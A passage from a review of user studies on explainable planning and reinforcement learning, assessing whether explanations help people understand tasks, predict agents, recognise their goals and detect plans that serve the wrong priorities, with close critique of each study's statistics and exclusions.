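Experience with the tool seems to matter in Rovers. Among participants who received explanations, those who had used it before did better than newcomers, and by 30 minutes the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Among experienced participants alone, the advantage of explanations looked larger than in the full sample but was still not significant (p-values between 0.17 and 0.50).

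### People removed after random assignment

Random assignment makes a comparison fair only if the researchers keep everyone in it. Eifler and colleagues excluded people in the explanation group who asked no questions during the main task. They could not apply the same rule to the control group, who had no way to ask questions.

According to the thesis, the researchers removed 5 of the 92 people assigned to work without explanations (about 5%). They removed 31 of the 139 assigned to work with explanations (about 22%) when these people first took part. Both figures include people who did not take the study seriously, but in the 2021 study, all 11 people removed from the explanation group had asked no questions.

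People who ignore a tool that could earn them money may also make little effort. Suppose explanations have no effect, and in each group one person in five makes little effort and scores 40% while the others score 80%. The control group averages 72%. If the researchers remove the low scorers from the explanation group only, that group averages 80%, and the explanations appear to raise scores by 8 percentage points.

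The usual protection is to compare participants by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the explanations. This measures the effect of offering explanations rather than reading them. The published comparisons do not include this analysis.

In the researchers' defence, they disclosed the removals and had a sensible reason for them, since a person who never asks a question has not seen an explanation and can't show what effect it has. They had also made everyone in the explanation group ask at least one question in a practice task, so those who later asked none knew how to.

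The advantage did not grow with the share of people removed. The researchers removed the largest share in Transport, 16 of 66 people with explanations and 2 of 52 without, yet those groups were level after nine minutes. In Parent's Afternoon they removed a smaller share, 11 of 81 compared with 2 of 52, and the advantage was greater. (After removals, the thesis reports 70 people with explanations in this task, while the 2022 paper reports 50.) In Rovers they removed 6 of 56 compared with 1 of 51 and found no significant advantage.

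The most helpful check comes from people who returned for Parent's Afternoon after doing Transport. The researchers removed none of them from Parent's Afternoon, and those with explanations still scored higher (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 after 9, 18 and 30 minutes). This check is only partial because these people had already passed the filter in Transport, where the removals were most lopsided, so one group had still lost its non-askers and the other had not. The removals probably made the explanations look somewhat more effective than they were, but they don't easily account for an advantage that was strongest in Parent's Afternoon and absent in Rovers.

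### Learning the task or using a search aid

Even if the advantage in Parent's Afternoon is entirely real, it may not mean that people understood the task better, because they had access to the answers while they searched for a plan.

A parent's current plan might cover shopping and cooking, for 3 points. She asks why it leaves out the match and learns that adding it would mean giving up cooking. The match is worth 3 points and cooking 2, so she swaps them and reaches 4, the best possible score. She had to read one answer and compare two numbers, and her score would stay the same if she forgot the conflict a minute later.

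The same routine works in larger tasks. A participant can ask about each missing goal, work out how to make room for it while losing the fewest points, and make the swap if it raises the total. Sometimes the tool shows that a goal can be added without giving anything up, so the participant can just add it. People who follow this routine are using the explanations to search for a better plan, which they can do without understanding the task.

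To test whether participants learned the conflicts or relied on the tool's answers, researchers could remove the explanations after the main task and ask which combinations of goals are achievable. They could also keep the conflicts the same and change how many points each goal is worth. If cooking were now worth 5 points, participants who had learned the conflicts could adjust immediately, while those who had relied on the answers would have to start asking again. None of the goal-conflict studies included such a test. Participants who came back for another session worked on a different task, so their later scores reflect their experience with the tool rather than their memory of the conflicts.

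Eifler and colleagues argue that participants had to understand the conflicts in order to do well. This is true to the extent that participants had to understand each answer well enough to act on it, but not everyone did. In the 2021 study, three participants were unsure whether adding a goal meant giving up one goal from a conflicting set or all of them. By the definition of a minimal conflict, giving up one is enough, although the paper's comment on the confusion appears to give the opposite answer.

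Evidence about how people used the explanations is mixed. They asked about one question per plan, often after looking at a few plans, and were more likely to ask when their selection turned out to be impossible. In Transport, they asked at least one question about 68% of impossible selections and 53% of possible ones. They seem to have consulted the explanations as needed, like a reference. But a task with dozens of conflicts takes many questions to learn, because each answer covers only a few, so someone who was learning might ask at the same rate.

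Participants' own accounts are also mixed on whether the explanations improved understanding. One participant used the answers as a search aid, to "help guide in what to change". Another used them to work out "the most frequently conflicting goals", which requires combining several answers into an understanding of the whole task.

The researchers also asked how confident people were that they knew which goals could be achieved together. This measure is closer to the definition of task understanding than the scores are, but it did not differ significantly between the groups in any of the three tasks. People can be wrong about what they know, so the explanations may still have taught them something, but the evidence for better understanding comes only from the scores.

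The 2022 study gives reasonable evidence that goal-conflict explanations can help people find better plans, but much weaker evidence that people learn the task from them. This difference may not matter much to the intended users. A mission planner who wants a good compromise between conflicting requests can use the tool whenever they need it, and it is worth having if it leads to better compromises. The difference does matter for the argument that explanations help people judge planners, because that argument depends on people knowing something about the task when they see the next plan.

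### Conversation instead of fixed answers

Letting people ask questions more flexibly might help if understanding depends on getting the right answer at the right moment. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 131 people. One group of 65 chose from a fixed set of questions and received simple template answers. The other 66 could type any question or pick one that the system suggested, and a language model put the answers into ordinary prose. The conflicts were computed exactly, and in the same way, for both groups.

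People could ask a wider range of questions than in the earlier studies, including how to achieve a goal as well as why the plan left it out. To answer, the system computes corrections, which are minimal sets of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable. These give people a way to repair the problem that a conflict reveals in their selection. The three-goal example has two corrections, since removing either the match or the cooking is enough.

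Everyone practised on a small task and then had 15 minutes for a family timetable with 19 activities, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. The maximum score was 27. People who conversed with the system averaged 20.8 points and people who used templates averaged 20.5. This difference was not statistically significant, but individual scores varied so widely that the result does not prove the two interfaces are equally good. Ten people in the conversation group and nine in the template group found the best possible combination. The conversation group gave significantly higher ratings for how much the explanations had helped them improve their plans and made the task easier.

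A simple explanation for the similar scores is that both groups had access to the same facts about conflicts, and the wording did little to make those facts more useful for finding a plan. The language model's errors are probably not the reason. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, is small and newer ones have overtaken it, but in a check of 100 questions it correctly identified the type of question and the goals concerned in 91.

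The conversation changed how people searched. They asked 11.4 questions on average, half the template group's 22.8, but one typed question could trigger many queries, and their questions produced an average of 41.7 queries per person. The system suggested about 62% of their questions. One frequent suggestion was to ask whether any other goals could be added while keeping the current ones. A person who accepts it receives a list of goals to tick, which helps them search but could let them gain points without learning any of the conflicts.

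In the conversation group, people who asked more questions scored higher (correlation 0.33, p = 0.007), but the template group showed no such link. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that conversation helps people who engage with it. As in the 2021 study, effort could also explain the link, because participants chose how many questions to ask, and those who tried harder may have both asked more and scored higher.

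Fouilhé and colleagues did not include a group without explanations because the 2022 study had already found goal-conflict explanations better than none. Their experiment therefore cannot strengthen that finding or address its weaknesses. They too removed people who never used the explanations, but they did so in both groups, so the removals are less likely to have favoured one of them.

### Written directions on a map

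Good and bad explanations may have very different effects, but comparing explanations with no explanation cannot show this. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, varied the quality of explanations in a navigation game. The player must reach a hidden treasure on a grid in as few steps as possible but can see only nearby squares. A partner who sees the whole map writes a message to help.

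Unlike the plan explanations discussed so far, these messages tell people what to do or where to go and seldom give reasons, so they are closer to plans than to explanations of why a plan is good. The experiments are still relevant because they measure how much people unfamiliar with the task improve their actions when they get information from someone who knows it.

First, 50 people wrote messages for 24 maps, producing 1,200 in total, with an average length of 21 words. To rank them, the researchers used a language model to turn each message into instructions for a simulated player. A message scored well if the simulated player usually found the treasure, took a short path and rarely had to go back to the message for new instructions. In symbols, with positive weights α, β and γ:

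score = −α × (returns to the message) − β × (length of the shortest successful path) + γ × (share of attempts that succeeded)

The researchers then chose a good, a medium and a bad message for each map. Another 50 people played without messages, and 150 played with one message per map. Each of the 150 received equal numbers of good, medium and bad messages, but which maps had which kind varied from person to person.

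Messages shortened the path by an average of 7.7 steps (95% interval 6.1 to 9.1). Each improvement in quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, saved about 3.7 steps (interval 3.0 to 4.3). Replacing a bad message with a good one therefore shortened the path nearly as much as having a message instead of none. A separate group of 50 people, who saw the full maps, also rated the good messages most helpful and the bad ones least helpful.

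The finding about message quality is firmer than the comparison with no message, because the same people played with good, medium and bad messages. The people who played without messages came from a separate experiment, so the researchers had not randomly assigned players to the two groups. Both groups came from the same recruitment site and had the same maps and instructions, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the whole saving.

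Zhou and colleagues note that much research treats explanations as a way to help people learn how something works so that they can apply the knowledge elsewhere, whereas everyday explanations often guide the next action. They designed their experiments to measure the second effect. The players had the message while they travelled, and the researchers did not test whether the players could find the treasure again without it.

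The content of the messages suggests how the two purposes might be connected. Some messages gave actions, such as going up twice, and others described where the treasure was, such as the top-left corner. Messages that gave actions led to shorter paths, averaging 25 steps compared with 34 for messages that did not. But a list of moves is of little use after a wrong turn, whereas someone who knows the treasure is in the top-left corner can work out a new route. On the harder maps, messages that contained only actions received lower ratings, while ratings for messages that combined actions with a location did not drop. The raters could see the whole map and could not get lost, so their ratings show which messages seemed robust to them.

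## Whether explanations help people predict an agent or recognise its goal

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) expect a good mental model, or working picture of how an agent decides, to help a person understand what the agent does. They expect a very good one to let the person predict what it will do next. For example, a parent who understands the task knows that the match rules out cooking dinner, but needs a mental model of the planner to predict which one it would drop.

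Researchers test people's mental models of an agent mainly by asking them to predict its next action, name its goal, or describe how it decides. A person can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a family's route planner always picks the route that uses the least fuel, usually the flat road around the hill. The father has noticed that it goes around the hill, so he predicts the next turning correctly, but he thinks it is avoiding traffic in the village. The mother knows that it is saving fuel but assumes the short road over the hill uses the least, so she predicts the wrong turning. Their daughter can explain that the planner adds up the fuel for each stretch of road and picks the route with the lowest total, but she can't predict the turning because she doesn't know the figures.

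### Describing an agent without predicting it

Anderson and colleagues used two of these tests on the same people. They recruited 124 participants at a university, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank in the middle of a map. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four targets. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage.

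The agent had learned the game through reinforcement learning, and it estimated its future points separately for each type of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. If Q_c(s, a) is the estimate for reward type c when the agent takes action a in situation s, its overall estimate is the sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

One explanation, called reward bars, showed the agent's separate estimates for each target. If the agent estimated that attacking a target would earn 120 points from enemy forts and lose 30 for damage to friends, the bars would show +120 and −30, for a total of 90. The agent attacked the target with the highest total. The other explanation was a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the agent's input that most affect its estimates. The researchers made these maps by altering a property of an object, such as turning an enemy into a friend, and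 measuring how much the estimates changed.

Participants saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At each decision, they predicted which target the agent would choose before seeing its choice and any explanation, so an explanation could only help them predict later decisions. After the last decision, participants described in their own words how the agent decided, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

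People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars seem to have contributed more than saliency maps. The difference between everyone who saw the bars and everyone who did not was significant (p = 0.012), but the corresponding difference for saliency maps was not (p = 0.086). Some of the advantage probably came from participants repeating what was on the screen. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars, which displayed expected scores.

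The explanations did not produce a comparable improvement in predictions. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. On four decisions, at least 75% of people without explanations were right, which left little room for improvement. On others, the agent did something people found counter-intuitive, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere when a friend was under threat, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. On three decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. Some people with both explanations complained of too much information, and that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

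A possible objection is that right-or-wrong scoring is too crude to detect an improvement. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, therefore gave partial credit based on the agent's own estimates:

loss in value = agent's estimate for its chosen action − agent's estimate for the predicted action

The original scoring of the 2019 data treated all wrong predictions alike. Koujalgi and colleagues rescored the predictions by how many points each would lose compared with the agent's best choice. At the first decision in the tank game, for example, the agent valued the four targets at 31, −28, −284 and −313 points, so predicting the second-best target would lose 59 points and predicting the worst would lose 344. The rescoring still showed no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.87). Scoring predictions by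 their place in the agent's ranking gave the same result (p = 0.59).

They also ran a new experiment with 86 people and a board game, in which an agent tried to get four pieces in a row on a board of 36 squares. Only 10, 3 and 3 people correctly predicted the first three moves, but about nine in ten predicted the fourth, which won the game. When nearly everyone is wrong or right, a study is unlikely to detect any effect of explanations. With partial credit for near misses, the only significant difference was on the first move, where people who saw one particular pair of displays did worse than people with no explanation. They chose squares that the agent ranked 15 places below its own choice on average, compared with 11 places for people with no explanation. With several measures, four moves and eight groups, a single p-value of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

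The tank game therefore gives fairly good evidence that explanations can help people describe an agent, but no evidence that they help people predict it. The participants may have learned that the agent weighs future gains against future losses without learning how much weight it gives to each. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a 2025 thesis by Rithika Narayan, shows why the weights matter. In one of its tasks, a taxi robot delivers a package and incurs a penalty for every step and every patch of mud. The robot's destination is obvious, but predicting its route requires knowing how many extra steps it will take to avoid mud. On one test in an earlier study with the same tasks, most of the wrong answers were routes through mud that the taxi would have gone around.

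For a thesis, Narayan taught 39 people the behaviour of two robots through demonstrations and tested whether explaining their own reasoning or correcting a wrong route helped them learn more. Neither method significantly improved their predictions, immediately or about a day later. The groups using these methods improved between the two tests while the control group got worse, so Narayan suggests that both methods improve memory. However, this difference was not significant either, and only 30 people took the second test.

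### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

The best-known positive result comes from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019). Its agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, raise an army and attack an opponent. The researchers drew a causal diagram by hand, in which supply depots and barracks make a larger army possible and a larger army destroys more of the enemy. As the agent learned to play, their program used the agent's experience to estimate how strongly each action affected each of these quantities.

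The program uses the diagram to answer questions such as "Why not build barracks?" It follows the chains of effects from the agent's action and from the suggested alternative, and reports where they differ. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot when the best number would be three. The program answers that building a supply depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots to destroy enemy units and buildings. To keep answers short, the program gives only the immediate effect of an action and the last step before the reward.

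Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly among four groups. One group received these short causal explanations, and another a more detailed version. A third received explanations from an older method, which only named a relevant quantity that the action was likely to increase. The control group received no explanations. Everyone watched five short clips of the game, and people in the explanation groups could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. Four clips showed behaviour that an earlier explanation covered, and four required people to combine several explanations.

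A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned nothing, so the maximum was 16.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | p-value compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Short causal | 10.90 | 0.006 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 0.097 |
| Relevant quantity | 8.97 | 0.93 |
| None | 8.53 | – |

A person who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8, and the control group scored barely higher. Participants hardly ever chose this answer, however, and the scores are easier to interpret as numbers of correct predictions. People with short causal explanations got about 5.5 of the eight right, compared with about 4.2 for people without explanations. The short causal explanations also did significantly better than the older method (p = 0.034), which suggests that the benefit came from their content and not merely from having something to read.

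This study gives better evidence than the tank game that explanations can improve prediction, because participants couldn't see any explanations during the test. However, the researchers removed people who spent too little time viewing explanations and answering questions, and they don't report how many they removed from each group. As with the goal-conflict studies, the removals could have favoured the explanation groups.

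Explanations that improved prediction did not clearly increase trust. Participants rated how predictable, reliable and safe the agent was, and how confident they were in it. The causal groups tended to give higher ratings, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that it was not a trustworthy player. If the agent played badly, better understanding should not have raised trust. Anderson and colleagues report no result for trust.

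The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why explanations improved prediction in only one of them. The StarCraft participants could choose their questions and received answers in words, while participants in the tank game had to interpret charts. The StarCraft agent was also fairly easy to summarise, since a simple statistical model built on the causal diagram predicted its actions with 94.7% accuracy.

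More recent studies also report gains, but on weaker evidence. *CausalXRL* (2026) tested causal diagrams for another strategy game in a very small study of experts, and reports a score of 8 out of 8 on behaviour prediction for participants who had the diagrams. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, asked 21 people to predict what a team of robots would do. Participants answered far more questions correctly with the paper's new explanations than with an adapted older method, with effect sizes above 2, but the study did not test anyone without an explanation. The new explanations included tasks that the robots might do, while the older method listed only those it treated as certain. Participants could see the explanation while they answered, so the new method gave them necessary information that the older one left out.

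### Recognising the goal

A reinforcement learning agent aims for the highest total reward over a whole game, which may take hundreds of actions. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, therefore tested whether people could recognise what an agent was trying to achieve. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning.) They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, an arcade game in which the player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. Energy pills turn the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them. Each agent received rewards for something different:

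- eating dots
- eating energy pills and blue ghosts
- staying alive
- losing a life as soon as possible

The 100 participants, recruited online, saw a game position and an explanation of one agent's decision in it, then chose that agent's goal from the list. They answered four questions for each of four explanation methods. Guessing would get 25% right. The researchers paired every position with all four agents, so the position alone gave no clue to the right answer.

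| Method | What participants saw | Correct goals | Rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of the agent in a similar position during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Optimal Action Description | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
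| SARFA | A saliency map for the agent's next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the videos led to clearly better results than guessing for all four goals. Even with the videos, accuracy ranged from 69.3% for pills and ghosts to 40.5% for dots. An agent that eats dots also runs into energy pills, and participants mistook it for the pill-and-ghost agent slightly more often than they identified it correctly.

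The overall score for TRD Summarisation, the chart of expected rewards, is above 25% mainly because of one goal. Participants recognised the agent that wanted to lose a life 50.5% of the time. Since the four goals came up equally often, the average for the other three must have been:

(4 × 34.9 − 50.5) ÷ 3 = 29.7%

This is not much better than guessing. The agent whose goal was to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, because it lost half a point for each step it survived. Participants could identify it by seeing that its expected rewards were below zero, without understanding the rest of the chart. To tell the other three apart, they had to work out how often each agent would receive rewards and how large those rewards would be.

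The description of the next action also did well on only one goal, staying alive, with 46.5% correct, while the same calculation gives an average of 22.8% for the other goals. Participants chose "staying alive" in 144 of 400 answers for this method, although it was correct in only about 100. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to survive. When people favour one answer, the score for that goal rises and the scores for the others fall, so reporting only the best goal can make this bias look like understanding.

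The saliency maps seem to have misled people. For every goal, the most popular answer was wrong. A map may highlight the dots because they affect the agent's next move, but a participant can easily conclude that the agent's goal is to eat them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already found that the explanations researchers drew from saliency maps of game-playing agents were often subjective and impossible to disprove. In an earlier Pacman experiment, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that saliency maps did not help people predict the agent any more than plain screenshots did.

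The videos' success is also easy to explain, since a video of an agent chasing ghosts comes close to showing its goal directly. The experiment had no group that watched ordinary footage of each agent, so it can't show whether choosing a clip from a similar position is any better than letting people watch the agent play.

### Confident and wrong

Towers and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in each answer. With the videos, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy: participants got 60.3% of their very confident answers right and 31.2% of their unconfident ones. With the description of the next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 of 400 answers, but only about 28% of those 220 were right. Of the 48 very confident answers, 20.8% were right.

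After using each method, participants rated how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal. These ratings did not correlate with accuracy. People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the videos, although they identified nearly twice as many goals with the videos. They rated the chart of expected rewards lowest, but it produced the second-highest accuracy. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, which may have led people to think they understood the agent.

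Four questions per method are too few to measure each participant's ability precisely, which would weaken any correlation between ratings and accuracy. Towers and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing and that the agents sometimes played poorly. If an agent is meant to survive but runs into a ghost, its goal is hard to recognise from any explanation. These problems could explain some of the low accuracy, but participants who noticed them should have been less confident.

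### Choosing a test

Gyevnar and Towers proposed goal recognition earlier in 2025 as one of several objective tests. Some of these tests suit developers looking for faults in an agent, and others suit people who work alongside one.

| Test | What researchers measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Whether people predict the agent's next action or actions | People may guess, and one action reveals little about a long plan |
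| Goal | Whether people pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Whether people know what the agent is trying to do over the next few actions | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Changed situation | Whether people know what would have to change for the agent to act differently | Some explanations contain the answer |
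| Joint task | How well a person and an agent perform together | They may succeed without any explanation |
| Conflict | How often a person and an agent get in each other's way | It is hard to measure |
| Time | How long people take to answer or finish | Times vary for many reasons unrelated to the explanation |

The choice of test also limits which explanations researchers can compare fairly, because people can read off the answer if the explanation contains it. *ReShap* (2026) describes a borderline case, in which participants predict a game agent's action while looking at a readable version of its policy. This is a useful test of whether they can follow the policy, but not of whether they have learned how the agent behaves.

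Gyevnar and Towers recommend collecting people's ratings of explanations as well as objective test scores. Ratings may indicate whether people would be willing to use an explanation, which test scores cannot. Researchers can also compare ratings with scores to find explanations that leave people confident but wrong. Gyevnar and Towers warn that such people may be worse off than those who received no explanation.

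They also recommend including a condition without explanations and suggest that a plain description of the agent's next action could serve as one. The Ms. Pacman study included such a description but treated it as one of its four explanations. Compared with that description, the saliency maps were worse, and the chart of expected rewards was better mainly at revealing the agent whose goal was to lose a life.

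### Understanding the algorithm itself

The goal of route-finding software is usually obvious, but how it searches is harder to understand. *Algorithmic transparency in path planning* (Zou and Borst, 2025) tested whether pictures of the search could teach this to 40 university staff and students who were not experts in such algorithms. Half studied Theta*, which searches a grid square by square and straightens the route wherever nothing blocks the way. The other half studied Informed RRT*, which scatters random points across the map, joins them into a branching tree of possible routes and keeps improving the best one.

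The display added information in five stages. It first showed the final route and the limits of the search area, then added the grid or random points, the places the program had explored, the tree of possible routes, and finally an animation of the whole search. Participants could add obstacles and run the program again. At every stage they answered the same eight questions about how the algorithm worked and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

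| Algorithm | Correct answers, first stage | Correct answers, last stage | Confidence, first stage | Confidence, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta* | 32% | 54% | 58.5 | 75.2 |
| Informed RRT* | 47% | 63% | 57.3 | 72.8 |

The improvements in accuracy were statistically significant but amounted to fewer than two more correct answers out of eight. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the program and from seeing the same questions five times. "Unable to answer" counted as wrong, so accuracy could also have risen because people became more willing to guess.

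Zou and Borst expected the random algorithm to be harder to understand than Theta*, but people answered more questions about it correctly. They suggest that the scattered points made its strategy easy to see. Theta* looked orderly but was easier to misread, because its straight routes led some participants to think it considered the corners of obstacles. Someone who believed this might still predict its routes quite well while being wrong about how it finds them.

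More detail led some people to change correct answers to wrong ones, because the display marked whole grid squares as explored although Theta* works with points. Confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but it rose for both as the display became more detailed, so people could become surer of a wrong answer, as in the Ms. Pacman study.

### What prediction leaves out

People can predict what an agent will do without judging whether it is doing the right thing. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) instructed participants to guess a language model's answer to a question even if they believed that answer was wrong. Similarly, a person who recognises that a Pacman agent's goal is to lose a life can correctly predict that it will run towards a ghost, whether or not anybody wanted such an agent.

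High prediction scores may also depend more on the agent than on the explanation. People often predict an agent by asking what they would do in its place. This works when the agent behaves conventionally, as it seems to have done at the four decisions in the tank game that most people predicted without help. If the agent makes a mistake that the person would also make, the person will predict it correctly without recognising it as a mistake.

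The tank agent greatly overestimated how much it would lose in future by harming its friends, even when it was about to attack an enemy. The fault came from its training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random while exploring. By the time of the experiment it attacked friends only when it had no other choice, so a participant could predict its target correctly without noticing that its estimates were wrong. Only eight of the 124 participants pointed out the problem, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

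A parent who knows that the planner always takes the main road can predict its route correctly every day without knowing that the back road is now faster. To judge the plan, the parent would also need to know about the alternative, so experiments on whether people spot bad plans have to test for that knowledge separately.

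## Whether explanations help people spot bad plans

Plans can be bad in three ways, only one of which a reader can detect from the steps alone. An invalid plan contains an impossible step or never reaches its goals. If the family's plan has the father driving the children home from the match before anyone has taken them there, a careful reader can find the fault by following the plan from the start. A valid but inefficient plan reaches the goals, but a more efficient plan exists. If the plan sends the parents by the long road, they can tell it is a poor choice only if they know the short road is open.

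A plan can also be the best possible for the wrong priorities. If the planner minimizes fuel but the parents care about arriving on time, the route it chooses may make them miss the start of the match. To notice this mismatch, they need to know the alternatives and the advantages and disadvantages of each.

Software can catch invalid plans, and an optimal planner avoids waste if its description of the task is accurate. But no program can check a plan against priorities it hasn't been given, so human judgement matters most for catching plans that conflict with them.

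### Measuring acceptance and rejection

Researchers who study automated advice often sort people's decisions using signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements.

| | Person accepts the plan | Person rejects the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Good plan | Hit | Miss |
| Bad plan | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Here, "false alarm" confusingly means accepting a bad plan. The term comes from experiments in which people had to say whether a signal was present, and in these studies the "signal" is a good plan.

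Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be high even for someone who accepts every plan. Suppose 90% of a planner's plans are good. A person who approves every plan without reading it has an accuracy of 90% but never stops a bad plan. Another person who accepts 85% of the good plans and rejects 80% of the bad ones has a lower accuracy, 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 80% = 84.5%.

Two other measures separate the ability to tell plans apart from the inclination to accept them. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then:

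sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A person who accepts good and bad plans at the same rate has a sensitivity of 0. A negative bias means the person leans towards accepting plans.

A person with high sensitivity can still accept many bad plans. Someone who accepts 84% of good plans and 16% of bad ones has a sensitivity of about 2 and no bias. Sensitivity is also about 2 for someone who accepts 98% of good plans and 50% of bad ones. Studies therefore also need to report the correct rejection rate.

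### Plans that serve the wrong priorities

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) reports the most direct test of whether plan explanations help people spot a planner with the wrong priorities. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical description of a task with uncertain outcomes.) In the experiment, a robot had to deliver a package in a building. It could save time by driving fast past obstacles, which risked a collision, or by cutting through private areas, which would disturb the people there.

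Each participant received prices for travel time (such as $1 per second), collisions and intrusiveness to use as their own priorities. They then saw the robot's proposed route on a map and had to decide whether it was the best one available at those prices. The robot had planned half of the routes with the participant's priorities and the rest with different priorities that the researchers drew at random. Every route worked and was optimal for some set of priorities, so participants could not find a bad one by looking for errors.

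The control group saw the route and its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other group saw the same information and a contrastive explanation, which compared the route with up to three alternatives. For each of the three measures, the program looked for a route that did better than the proposed one and reported what would get worse in return. The explanation ended with a justification of the robot's choice. For example, participants might read that another route was five minutes shorter but would raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4, and that the saving was not worth the extra risk.

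Suppose the robot's proposed route takes 600 seconds with 0.2 expected collisions, an alternative takes 300 seconds with 0.6, and the two are equally intrusive. If a person pays $1 per second and $100 per collision, the proposed route costs $620 and the alternative $360, so the person should reject the robot's plan. If a collision costs $1,000, the proposed route costs $800 and the alternative $900, so the alternative is no reason to reject the plan. A person in the control group could calculate the proposed route's cost in either case, but would have to find the alternative on the map and estimate its cost unaided.

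Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people online and removed seven who miscalculated the cost of a plan or failed an easy test problem. This left 49 people in the control group and 50 with explanations. The removals are less worrying than those in the goal-conflict studies, because both groups had to meet the same standard and ended up almost equal in size. There were 48 combinations of prices and routes, and each person judged three, for 297 judgements in total.

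#### From coefficients to probabilities

The paper reports its main result as the coefficients of a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts the odds of a right answer:

logarithm of the odds = 0.75 + 1.34 (if the person has explanations) − 1.01 (if the priorities are misaligned)

For a person with explanations who judges a misaligned plan, the sum is 0.75 + 1.34 − 1.01 = 1.08. The odds are e^1.08, or about 2.9 to 1, and the probability of a right answer is 2.9 ÷ (1 + 2.9), or about 75%. The same calculation for the other cases gives these estimates for a typical participant and a typical question:

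| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly accepts an aligned plan | 68% | 89% |
| Correctly rejects a misaligned plan | 44% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.3 | 1.9 |

Without explanations, people accepted 68% of the aligned plans and 56% of the misaligned ones, so they could barely tell them apart. With explanations, they accepted 89% of the aligned plans and 25% of the misaligned ones. The share of misaligned plans they stopped, which matters most for safety, rose from 44% to 75%.

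Sukkerd and colleagues describe people with explanations as "3.8 times more likely to be correct", but 3.8 is an odds ratio. For misaligned plans, the odds of a right answer rise from 0.77 to 2.9 with explanations, while the probability rises from 44% to 75%, which is 1.7 times as high. For aligned plans, the probability with explanations is 1.3 times the 68% without them.

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.03 to 7.12. If the other coefficients stay fixed, this corresponds to participants rejecting 61% to 85% of misaligned plans when given explanations. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but even the low end is well above the 44% rejected without explanations.

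The percentages also assume that explanations help equally with both kinds of plan, because the model has no interaction term. Sukkerd and colleagues tested for a difference, found none that was statistically significant, and left the term out. However, each combination of group and plan type had only about 75 judgements, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The lack of an interaction term in the model matters most for bias. If explanations only made people more suspicious, people would reject more plans of both kinds, which would help with misaligned plans and hurt with aligned ones. A model without an interaction term cannot represent these opposite effects. The bias calculated from it is about −0.3 in both groups, but that similarity results from the model's structure and is not evidence that explanations left bias unchanged. The rise in sensitivity is more reliable,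 because sensitivity would be much the same if the effect were larger than estimated for one kind of plan and smaller for the other.

#### Confidence, and what made the difference

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4. Explanations raised the average from about 2.8 to 3.2, a much smaller change than in accuracy. In both groups, confidence was almost the same for misaligned plans as for aligned ones. Participants without explanations were therefore fairly confident in their answers about misaligned plans, even though most of those answers were wrong.

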